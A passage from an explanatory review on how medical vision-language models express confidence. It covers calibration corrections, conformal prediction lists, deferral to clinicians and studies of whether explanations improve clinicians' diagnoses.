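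A more accurate model can be more confident in its mistakes. *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) tested six vision-language models with questions about single brain MRI slices, such as whether a tumour was visible. Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate, at 67%, but its average confidence when wrong was 97%, the highest of the six. It still made the fewest confident mistakes in total, because it made fewer mistakes overall. Medical training didn't lower confidence in wrong answers, which averaged 95% for MedGemma-4B and 92% for Gemma-3-4B, the general model MedGemma-4B is based on.

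For referral, the more serious fault is confidence that barely changes from case to case. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, gave three models photographs from 318 patients and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. All three models gave their leading diagnoses an average rating between 4.1 and 4.2. The ratings had almost no relation to how sure the dermatologists were, with correlations of 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models were also overconfident. Diagnoses with the top rating matched at least one of three dermatologists 67% of the time for Gemini and 47% for GPT-4o-mini, with Claude in between. Those figures exaggerate the overconfidence somewhat, because the dermatologists often disagreed with one another.

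In one extreme case, an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave a confidence of exactly 90 for 99.4% of the children's wrist X-rays in the study *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*.

Language models can be better calibrated outside medicine. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested stated confidence on general multiple-choice questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 came close to perfect calibration, with an error of 0.059 on a smoothed version of ECE. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but its calibration error was nearly twice as large. These results show that overconfidence is not inevitable, but good calibration on general questions is weak evidence of good calibration on scans, where a model may misread the image without any sign of the error.

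### Correcting the number afterwards

If a model is reliably overconfident, a hospital can correct its scores without changing the model. One simple method, Platt scaling, uses a set of past answers that staff have marked right or wrong. It finds the two numbers, a and b, that make this formula fit those results best:

corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × confidence + b))

With a = 4 and b = −3.2, for example, a confidence of 95% becomes 65%, 80% becomes 50% and 60% becomes 31%.

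Byun and colleagues applied this to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The average ECE of the models' stated confidence fell from 0.243 to 0.038 on yes-or-no questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open questions. These figures overstate the improvement a little, because ECE is less dependable when most scores lie close to 100%. When the researchers also measured the error using groups with equal numbers of answers, it fell from 0.243 to 0.109 on yes-or-no questions, which is still a large improvement for a calculation that takes almost no computing power.

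The correction did not change the ranking. As long as a is positive, the formula always turns a higher confidence into a higher corrected confidence, so AUROC stays the same. Any monotonic correction, meaning one that preserves order, has the same limit. A wrong answer with 95% confidence will still rank above a right answer with 80% after the correction lowers those confidences to 65% and 50%.

That limit matters because the models' stated confidence was poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Its AUROC on yes-or-no questions was 0.52 for InternVL3-8B, 0.56 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 0.60 for Qwen3-VL-8B, both before and after the correction. A doctor would learn from the corrected scores roughly how often such a model is right, but very little about which answers to doubt.

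To change the order, the correction needs a second source of information. Byun and colleagues used a "hallucination score", which estimates whether an answer lacks support in the image. The model answers ten times from the original image and ten times from a slightly altered copy, and software computes the score from how the meanings of the answers vary within and between the two sets. The correction then becomes:

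corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × confidence + b × hallucination score + d))

Here b is negative, so two answers with the same 90% confidence can have different corrected values. AUROC rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points across all eight models, and by 7.3 on open questions. The AUROC of InternVL3-8B's stated confidence on open questions rose from 0.61 to 0.74.

The gain on yes-or-no questions was inconsistent. The difference between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" worked better for these questions, but many commercial products don't provide access to those scores. The hallucination score also requires 20 extra answers per question, although software can generate them at the same time.

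### Tying confidence to the image

High confidence doesn't show that a model used the scan. Lotfinia and colleagues found that confidence was no higher for correct answers that depended on the area radiologists had marked than for those that didn't. In a 2025 study, Restrepo and colleagues replaced the text with contradictory text, and both accuracy and calibration worsened. For LLaVA-Med and Llama 3.2, higher confidence even went with lower accuracy.

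Two studies from 2026 tried to make a model's confidence depend on the image. In *Just how sure are you?* (June 2026), Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues trained models on four versions of each multiple-choice question. The versions combined either the real image or a black rectangle with either the original answer options or a reshuffled set that included new wrong answers. The model answered each version ten times, and its share of correct answers became the target for its confidence.

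The training also penalized any difference between the change in a model's confidence and the change in its accuracy from one version to another. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with the real image and 30% with the black one, so its accuracy falls by 50 points. If its confidence falls only from 90% to 85%, the penalty is (0.05 − 0.50)², or about 0.20. Other parts of the training discouraged extreme confidence and kept the model's answers close to those it gave before training.

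These were the results for MedGemma-4B:

| Question set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (source of the training questions) | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 |

On questions like those used in training, this method made the model's confidence far better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though calibration became slightly worse. On MedXpertQA, a set of hard questions, calibration improved a great deal, but confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. None of the other methods tested could separate them on that set either, and doctors would most want a warning on hard cases.

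The comparison between versions seems to have contributed much of the performance, because AUROC on OmniMedVQA dropped by about a fifth without it. But the experiment altered the text of answer options, not patient histories, so it doesn't show that confidence would fall if the 79-year-old's old report contradicted her film.

In September, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) reported in *Separating Capability from Confidence* that training a model with rewards for correct answers pushed its stated confidence towards the maximum for nearly every question. Their method, DualRead, estimates confidence from the model's internal values instead of asking it for a number. It leaves the trained model unchanged and reads these values just before the model starts to answer and just after it finishes. Small added networks learn from past cases which values tend to go with right answers. The second reading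 also compares the answer with the image tokens that resemble it most. DualRead then averages the two readings.

The researchers also devised a test of whether confidence depends on the image. They replace the scan with another real scan for which the same question has a different correct answer. They keep only the cases where the model is right before the swap and wrong after it. The score is the share of these cases in which its confidence falls, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means confidence always falls, and 0.5 means it doesn't change in any consistent direction.

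| Model and source of confidence | AUROC, familiar questions | Image test, familiar questions | AUROC, six other sets | Image test, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, stated | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, DualRead | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, stated | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, DualRead | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The model's stated confidence barely changed when a swapped image made the answer wrong, while DualRead's confidence usually fell. On the familiar questions, DualRead's confidence still fell in most cases where the model gave the same answer to both images. The model's internal values therefore contain information about its mistakes that its stated percentage does not reflect.

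Much of that advantage disappeared on new question sets. A simpler method of reading internal values ranked answers slightly better than DualRead on those sets, and on one of them, counting agreement among eight repeated answers also beat DualRead for Qwen3-VL-2B. Both models are small, and a hospital can use DualRead only with access to the model's internal values, which commercial chatbots don't normally provide.

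Other training methods have aimed at calibration alone. Tang and Chen gave a model a list of possible answers and trained it to divide 100% among them, which cut calibration error by up to a factor of ten compared with a version that wrote its answers as text. The version that divided percentages also received more detailed training, so the format may not explain all of the improvement. For draft radiology reports, *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes training that lowered the ECE of whole-report confidence from 0.310 to 0.034 in a test of generalisation. Confidence in individual sentences, which would help a radiologist decide what to check, was harder to calibrate.

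### Why calibration can fail at another hospital

Even perfectly calibrated scores can become wrong when a model moves to a hospital where the disease is rarer. Suppose a model's scores for pneumonia are exactly right at a hospital where 30% of the patients it assesses have pneumonia. A second hospital, where the figure is 5%, starts using the same model. If pneumonia looks the same on film in both places, and so do the lungs of patients without it, the correct probability at the second hospital follows from the odds:

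new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at new hospital ÷ odds of disease at old hospital)

A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The overall odds of disease are 30/70 at the old hospital and 5/95 at the new one, so the same score at the new hospital means odds of 4 × (5/95) ÷ (30/70) = 0.49, or a 33% chance of disease.

| Score shown | True chance where 30% have pneumonia | True chance where 5% have pneumonia |
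|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% | 3% |

At the second hospital, two thirds of the patients with a score of 80% would not have pneumonia. AUROC would not show this. The disease rate can also shift within one hospital, and *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists the season among the common causes.

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) developed models for 30 medical imaging tasks on balanced data, then tested them on sets in which one class was up to ten times as common as another. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance. Temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, did not solve the problem. It can make a model less confident overall, but it can't shift the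 scores towards one class, such as "no pneumonia". A correction that used the local disease rate and allowed such a shift kept the error close to zero, even when the estimate of the rate was slightly off. Few developers seem to correct their models this way. Of 53 research papers that used the same data, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

The correction can introduce errors when the model also reads clinical text. Suppose the first hospital has more pneumonia only because more of its patients arrive with fever and a cough. If the model already accounts for those symptoms, its scores may be right at both hospitals, and adjusting them for the disease rate would count the symptoms twice. The correction also fails if patients without pneumonia look different at the new hospital, for instance because more of them have fluid in the lungs from heart failure.

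A hospital can check how far to trust a model's stated confidence by comparing the model's scores with the final diagnoses of its own patients. In Byun and colleagues' experiments, a correction that included the hallucination score became stable after only about 100 to 200 answers had been marked right or wrong. But if 5% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, a sample of 200 would include only about ten with the disease, so the hospital would need a much larger sample.

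## When should a model list several diagnoses or decline to answer?

For an ambiguous film like the 79-year-old's, the most accurate single answer may be "heart failure, 48%", which leaves out the diagnoses that make up the other 52%. Software can instead list every diagnosis that is still plausible (a prediction set) or withhold its answer and pass the case to a clinician (deferral). A list works well for an ambiguous film, but when a film is unfamiliar to the software, a list would be no more dependable than a single answer, so deferral is better.

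### Building a list that contains the right diagnosis 90% of the time

Split conformal prediction adjusts the length of the lists so that they contain the right diagnosis at a rate chosen in advance, called the coverage. The method works with any model that scores each possible diagnosis, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. It also needs calibration cases, which are patients with confirmed diagnoses whom the developers did not use for training. It has three steps:

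1. For each calibration case, compute a score: 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If a patient had pneumonia and the model gave pneumonia 70%, the score is 0.30. High scores mean bad mistakes.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and choose a cut-off. For 90% coverage with n cases, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 99 cases, that is the 90th smallest score.
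3. For a new patient, compute the same score for every possible diagnosis, and list each diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.80, so the software lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. For the 79-year-old, it might produce this:

| Diagnosis | Probability | Score | Listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 48% | 0.52 | Yes |
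| Pneumonia | 37% | 0.63 | Yes |
| Partly collapsed lung | 10% | 0.90 | No |
| Bleeding in the lung | 5% | 0.95 | No |

This works because, if the new patient resembles the calibration patients, the score for her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked with the 99 calibration scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case the list contains her true diagnosis. In general, with n calibration scores, the chance that the list contains the true diagnosis is at least 90% and, if no scores are tied, at most 90% + 1/(n + 1).

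This argument requires the new patient and the calibration patients to come from the same population, in the sense that nobody could tell from the scores which patient was the new one. It holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model gives many correct diagnoses a low probability, which raises the cut-off and makes the lists longer.

It also assumes that each patient has one true diagnosis and that the model can output it. IRENE, for instance, could never list heart failure. If the 79-year-old has both pneumonia and heart failure, a list naming both doesn't show whether they are alternatives or occur together.

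### What 90% coverage does not promise

The 90% is an average over patients. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population split into two groups, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%. If the lists always contain the right diagnosis for the larger group and never for the smaller one, coverage is exactly 90%. The smaller group might be older people with both a weak heart and a chest infection. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for each patient without further assumptions.

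A hospital can get the guarantee for a specific group, such as patients over 75, bedside films or patients with blank request forms, by choosing the group beforehand and calibrating on it separately. It can also calibrate separately for each disease, so that 90% of patients with pneumonia get a list that includes pneumonia. Each group needs at least nine calibration cases of its own for 90% coverage, and 19 for 95%. With only eight cases, the cutoff for 90% coverage would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the software has to list every diagnosis.

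The 90% is also an average over all the calibration samples a hospital might have collected, but a hospital normally calibrates once and then uses the same cut-off for months. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise nine types of tissue in microscope images of the colon, calibrated it many times on different small samples, and checked the coverage each time. With ten calibration cases, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%.

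Theory predicts almost the same figure. With ten cases and a 90% target, the cut-off is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% only if all ten cases come from the 85% of patients with the lowest scores. The chance of that is 0.85¹⁰, or 19.7%. The calibrations that fell below 85% were done correctly, and average coverage across all calibrations still met the 90% target.

In the experiment, the shortfall disappeared with 200 cases. By the same theory, true coverage with the 99 cases in the example above would usually be between about 84% and 95%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which usually keep true coverage between 88% and 92%.

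### Short lists that miss and long lists that say little

A method can meet its overall target while hardly ever listing an alternative. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah, May 2026) reports such a case. A model identified the organ shown in small abdominal CT images, and a common conformal method, tuned to keep lists short, turned the model's scores into lists of possible organs. The lists included the right organ for 93.2% of 17,778 images, but only ten lists named two or more organs, and only six of those ten included the right one.

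Ten images are too few to measure the failure precisely, and some of the ambiguity may come from low resolution, since the images were only 28 pixels wide. The other 17,768 images are more worrying. The model's top answer was right for 93.2% of images, already above the 90% target, so the method didn't need to add alternatives. As a result, about 1,200 images got a single wrong organ with no sign of doubt. For an accurate model, the lists will add almost nothing unless the hospital sets the target well above the model's accuracy.

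Octadion and colleagues instead tuned the method to raise the lowest coverage among short, medium and long lists. The method then listed more than one organ for 1,244 images, and overall coverage rose to 95.7%. The average list grew only from 1.00 to 1.09 organs.

Lists are most valuable when the model's first choice is wrong. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (Hu, Tripodi and colleagues, 2026) tested cancer models that used tissue images, gene activity or both, but no written history. When the first choice was wrong, the list still contained the true label in 79.7% of cases. However, the lists were long compared with the number of options, so some of this success could be due to chance. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how often the true label would be listed if the software filled the places after its first choice at random.

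| Task | Options | Average list | True label listed when first choice was wrong | With places filled at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of a type of DNA loss, breast cancer | 3 | 2.0 | 75.7% | 49% |
| Subtype of breast cancer | 4 | 2.0 | 72.6% | 33% |
| Part of the lung biopsied | 3 | 2.6 | 87.3% | 78% |
| Part of the lung with the tumour | 3 | 2.5 | 84.8% | 75% |

Compared with random filling, the lists did best on breast cancer subtypes, where they recovered the true label about twice as often. They had the highest recovery percentages on the lung tasks, but mostly because they included nearly every possible label. Lists were probably longer than average for the misclassified patients, so the figures for random filling are, if anything, too low.

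One patient's case in the study shows how a list can help. The model gave a 36.8% probability to a breast cancer subtype that would make her eligible for a particular drug, and 36.4% to her true subtype, for which the drug was unsuitable. The model's top answer alone would have been wrong. The list named three of the four subtypes, which would have shown her doctor that she needed further tests before treatment.

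### When new patients differ from the calibration patients

Coverage can fall far below its target when patients no longer resemble the calibration cases. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined models of tabular data, not images, before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage clustered near the 90% target in validation but ranged from 12% to 100% after the pandemic began.

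A model's lists may include the right diagnosis as often as intended overall, but less often for a particular disease. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) studied this in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* with models that compare a skin image with written descriptions of each disease. They calibrated the models on one collection of images and tested them on another. With an existing conformal method, one model's lists contained the right diagnosis for 96.4% of images, above the 95% target. For actinic keratosis, a rough patch of skin that can become cancerous, the figure was 77.0%.

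Akhtar and Tanveer's own method uses held-out cases to find diseases that the lists often miss, and loosens the cut-off for those diseases. Coverage for actinic keratosis rose to 97.0%, but across four models, the average list then contained 6.71 of the seven possible diagnoses. On a third collection of images, taken with ordinary cameras instead of skin microscopes, it contained 4.99 of five. Such a list almost certainly includes the correct diagnosis, but it barely narrows the possibilities for the doctor. Akhtar and Tanveer conclude that adjusting a cut-off can't separate diseases that the underlying model doesn't distinguish.

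Developers can also break the guarantee by using the same examples to adapt a model and to calibrate it. They may be tempted to do this because medical VLMs often need some examples from the hospital before they perform well. In *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) tried it with three medical VLMs on nine sets of images. Adapting the models raised accuracy by an average of 16.9 percentage points, but coverage fell below its target. A model does better on cases it has learned from than on new ones, so the scores for those cases are too low and the cut-off becomes too strict.

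The simple remedy is to keep separate cases for each purpose. When there are too few cases to split, the software can add the new patient to the examples and adapt the model again for each possible diagnosis, assuming that diagnosis is correct. It then lists the diagnoses under which the patient does not stand out from the other examples. This restored average coverage and shortened the lists by up to 27% compared with the unadapted models. Some of the nine sets still missed the target, partly because developers usually collect equal numbers of examples of each disease, while some diseases are much more common than others among patients.

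### From a list to a safe decision

A list that contains the right diagnosis can still lead to the wrong action. A doctor who reads "harmless mole, melanoma" might send the patient home. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) therefore measure severe-action errors, the share of patients with a serious disease for whom the software recommends a harmful action, such as routine follow-up for melanoma.

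One method chooses the list and the action together, weighing the burden of the action against the probability that the list contains the right diagnosis. If the action would harm a seriously ill patient, the method adds a penalty proportional to the model's probability that the patient is seriously ill. On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, this cut severe-action errors from 4.68% to 0.54%. The burden of the recommended actions, on a scale that clinicians helped to set, roughly tripled from 0.39 to 1.18, compared with 2.94 for always choosing the most cautious action.

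An observed error rate of 0.54% doesn't establish that the true rate is below 1%, because the number of seriously ill patients was small. Suppose that the true rate is exactly 1%. The chance of seeing no errors at all in n severe cases is then 0.99ⁿ. With 100 cases it is 37%, so a perfect record on 100 patients is weak evidence. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with the usual 95% confidence, the chance has to fall to 5%:

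0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99 = 298.1

A hospital therefore needs 299 cases of the serious disease with no errors. If 5% of its patients have the disease, it has to confirm the diagnoses of about 6,000 patients to find that many.

The requirement grows when developers compare several versions of a system, because one of them may have a perfect record by luck. Correcting for this, Li and Yu needed 1,233 severe cases from the COVID-19 collection, or 459 if they chose a single version beforehand, but they had only 366. Their software therefore did not certify a 1% limit for any of the three collections they tested. It did certify a 5% limit for the chest X-rays and for a set of skin images.

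It did not confirm even the 5% limit for squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, although there were no errors in 42 cases. The simple formula above shows why, since a perfect record on 42 patients is compatible with a true error rate of up to 6.9%. The correction raises that upper limit to 21.6%. Withholding confirmation is useful to a hospital, because "no errors in testing" would otherwise sound like proof of safety.

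The lists were still long, averaging 6.2 of the eight diagnoses for the skin images. The recommended action may be more useful to a doctor than a list that long. But Li and Yu compared the recommendations only with past diagnoses and did not use them to treat any patients.

### Answering some cases and passing on the rest

The simplest form of deferral sets a threshold: the model answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the case to a clinician. A higher threshold means fewer answers and, if the confidence scores are any good, fewer errors among them. The hospital, however, is responsible for the clinicians' errors too. In this invented example, a model and a group of clinicians could each read the same 1,000 films:

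| Model's confidence | Films | Model's errors | Clinicians' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 10 | 20 |
| Medium | 300 | 36 | 30 |
| Low | 200 | 74 | 50 |

The hospital can choose how many films to defer:

| Films passed to clinicians | Error rate of the model's answers | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 120 |
| Low confidence (200) | 5.8% | 96 |
| Low and medium confidence (500) | 2% | 90 |
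| All | No answers | 100 |

Deferring half the films to clinicians cuts the model's error rate on the rest from 12% to 2%. But the model and clinicians together still make 90 errors, compared with 100 if clinicians read every film, because the deferred films are difficult for clinicians too. The gain depends entirely on the model's confidence scores. If they separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, as is the case with the stated confidence percentages of several VLMs, the model's error rate would stay at 12% however many films it deferred.

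A threshold doesn't account for the clinicians' abilities. In learned deferral, a second model learns from past cases that include both the AI's answers and the clinicians' readings. It then sends each new case to the AI or a clinician, whichever is more likely to be right. CoDoC, an influential system from 2023, uses the AI's confidence score to make this choice. According to *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), it improved specificity in tests on breast cancer and tuberculosis and needed fewer human readings than having one or two clinicians read every image.

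A later system of this type grades liver scarring on CT scans. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the model was better at early scarring. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that dividing the work between them reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%.

Learned deferral methods can also learn to defer the wrong cases. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, compared two learned methods with five that defer whenever a measure of uncertainty passes a threshold. The task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in about 101,000 photographs of the retina, 3% of which showed the disease. Deferral should make the model more accurate on the photographs it keeps. With both learned methods,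 this accuracy rose at first, but it began to fall after one had deferred about 15% of the photographs and the other about 40%. One of the two, based on a design by Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), had mainly learned to defer photographs that showed glaucoma, whether or not its own answer would have been wrong.

*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* reports the original test of that design, in which it had worked well. It deferred 36% of patients to reach the same F1 score for detecting fluid around the lungs as a method that ignored uncertainty and deferred 69%. The difference between the two tests is a reason to test a deferral rule again for each new disease. Three of the five threshold methods improved steadily as they deferred more photographs, but one of the others got steadily worse.

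Most research on learned deferral uses simulated clinicians. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used readings from radiologists who had assessed 324 chest X-rays with and without an AI's help. The AI alone was right for 92.0% of findings, the radiologists alone for 91.9%, and the radiologists with the AI's help for 92.3%. Ordinary learned deferral did no better than the AI alone. When the system could also send a case to a radiologist together with the AI's answer, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system deferred 38.2% of cases.

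That is a large gain, but the system achieved it by learning a fixed rule about which types of finding to leave to the radiologist, not by recognising difficult films, since it did equally well when its only input was the name of the finding, such as "fracture". The radiologist still has to open every film to judge the findings left to them, so deferring 38.2% of the decisions might save little time. Sun and colleagues also pooled the readings of several radiologists into one, and a hospital would have to retrain the system for its own staff.

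### Unfamiliar images and missing inputs

A model can be confident about an image unlike any it has learned from, so a separate check has to catch such images. The one that Akhtar and Tanveer built measures how strange a new image is. One of its measures is the distance between the image's vector and those of familiar images. It then calculates the share of familiar images that are at least as strange:

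share = (1 + number of familiar images at least as strange) ÷ (1 + number of familiar images)

If three of 199 familiar images are at least as strange as the new one, the share is 4 ÷ 200, or 2%, counting the new image itself. The system defers any image with a share below 5%, so it should also defer about 5% of ordinary images by mistake.

How often the check deferred cases depended heavily on the model. On the skin photographs from ordinary cameras, it deferred 83.2% of cases with BiomedCLIP and 0.9% with OpenAI's CLIP. Yet CLIP's lists for those photographs contained all five diagnoses, so CLIP could not distinguish the diseases either. A low deferral rate is therefore weak evidence that a model suits a hospital's images. Removing the check also left coverage almost unchanged.

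Poor image quality and new equipment cause similar problems. When Wundram and Baumgartner added visual noise to their photographs, only two of the seven deferral methods still worked as intended. On photographs from a camera absent from the training data, none of their models detected glaucoma well enough for deferral to be worth testing. In that situation, the hospital should switch the model off for that camera instead of relying on it to defer the right patients.

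Missing inputs are much easier to detect, because ordinary software can check that an image file has arrived before the model runs. It can also compare the patient's name, the date and the body part in the file with those on the request. A hospital shouldn't leave these checks to the VLM, since some models diagnose melanoma even when no photograph is attached. If the request form is blank, the software can still run the model, but it should use a cut-off calibrated on patients without a request.

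### What remains for the clinicians

Deferral saves less work than the number of cases suggests. In the invented example, a low-confidence film takes a clinician five minutes and any other film takes one, so reading all 1,000 takes 1,800 minutes. If the model answers 800 and defers the 200 low-confidence films, clinicians still spend 1,000 minutes reading. They save 44% of their time, not 80%, and every film they read is a difficult one.

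Clinicians may read deferred films differently once a model has sorted them. Sun and colleagues could not measure this effect because they used readings that radiologists had made before any system sorted the films. A radiologist who sees only deferred films gets less practice with normal ones, and the disease may be far more common in the deferred films. With the glaucoma system that mostly deferred photographs showing the disease, an eye doctor might soon treat deferral as a sign of glaucoma. Hospitals can limit both problems by mixing in a random sample of the films that the model would have answered. Clinicians can then also find some of the model's confident mistakes, since nobody would otherwise check those films.

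The number of cases referred to a clinician depends heavily on the penalty that developers assign to using the clinician's time. When Li and Yu added referral as a possible action and assumed that it never caused harm, the total penalty on the chest X-rays fell from 1.08 to between 0.28 and 0.40, depending on the penalty for a referral. At the lowest referral penalty, the system referred every patient, which is the safest policy in theory but is equivalent to having no model.

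## Do explanations and uncertainty displays improve clinicians' decisions?

An explanation can make a clinician more willing to accept a model's advice, whether it is correct or wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, or automation bias, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. An average over all patients can hide both, so the most useful experiments report results separately for correct and wrong advice.

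### Heatmaps and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states assessed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

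The clinicians assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. Three of those six had predictions from an ordinary model, and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap (a saliency map) of the X-ray.

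Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Predictions shown | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model harmed clinicians' decisions far more than the ordinary model helped them. Heatmaps reduced the harm by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference. With the ordinary model, heatmaps added 1.5 points to the gain, which could also be due to chance.

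Based on these figures, clinicians would do better without a model that behaved like the biased one for more than about 20% of patients, or more than about 33% if it showed heatmaps. These limits are rough estimates because the study compared two kinds of model, and an ordinary model also makes mistakes.

Some of the heatmaps marked areas unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low-density bone, which is typical of old age. To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to notice the odd location, understand that the model used the patient's age as a shortcut, and discount the model's answer. Seven of the 14 intensive care clinicians Rahman interviewed thought explanations could ease mental overload and prompt safety checks, but there was little sign of this in Jabbour's experiment.

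Other studies of explanations have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. Only the improvement from adding the prediction was significant.

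Some of the favourable studies tested only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges this limitation, which also applies to Gaube and colleagues' experiment on marked X-rays. If all the advice is correct, any display that makes clinicians follow it more often will appear to make them more accurate.

### Why written explanations persuade

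In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared written explanations with saliency maps. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students with some training in reading chest X-rays, most of them not radiologists. Each read 80 X-rays, and each X-ray came with a short description of the patient and one suggested finding, such as "pneumonia". The suggestion had no explanation for 20 of the X-rays, a saliency map (Grad-CAM) for 20, a written explanation for 20, and both for 20. The suggestions were right 70% of the time in every condition.

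Averaged over all films, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the model's suggestion was wrong, participants with only a written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with only a map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. The text made participants more likely to agree with the model, so they also rejected fewer correct suggestions when the explanation was poor.

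Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, which is different from whether it was faithful to the model's computation. The most misleading combination was a wrong diagnosis with a largely correct written explanation, which made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree than they were without an explanation. For the 79-year-old, a model might write "hazy area at the base of the right lung, consistent with pneumonia". Her doctor can check the first half against the film and find it true, which can make pneumonia seem more likely even if the haze is fluid from heart failure.

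Maps were better at exposing errors, but only if their quality matched the correctness of the answer. A poor map beside a wrong answer served as a warning, but a poor map beside a right answer, or a convincing map beside a wrong one, lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. Combining text and map worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the answer, with accuracy 7.1 points higher than with text alone. A hospital can't show explanations only in those cases, because it would first need to know whether the answer was right.

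The participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them:

| Display | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Average time per film |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 seconds |
| Text and map | 2.05 | 43.1 seconds |
| No explanation | 2.98 | 36.0 seconds |
| Map | 3.11 | 39.6 seconds |

Clinicians liked text explanations best, although these led to more errors than maps when the model was wrong. They also estimated that the model was on average 17% less accurate with maps than with text, when it was equally accurate with both.

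*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), a smaller study, found a similar mismatch. It surveyed 33 participants, 15% of them medical students. They saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each of eight kinds of explanation, and with no explanation, then rated each option. Overall, half trusted the false diagnoses. Participants preferred a box on the image combined with a written report, which they scored 4.18 out of 5 for being understandable, but with it 32% of their own diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. Each method had only one incorrect example, so the differences between methods may reflect how hard the examples were.

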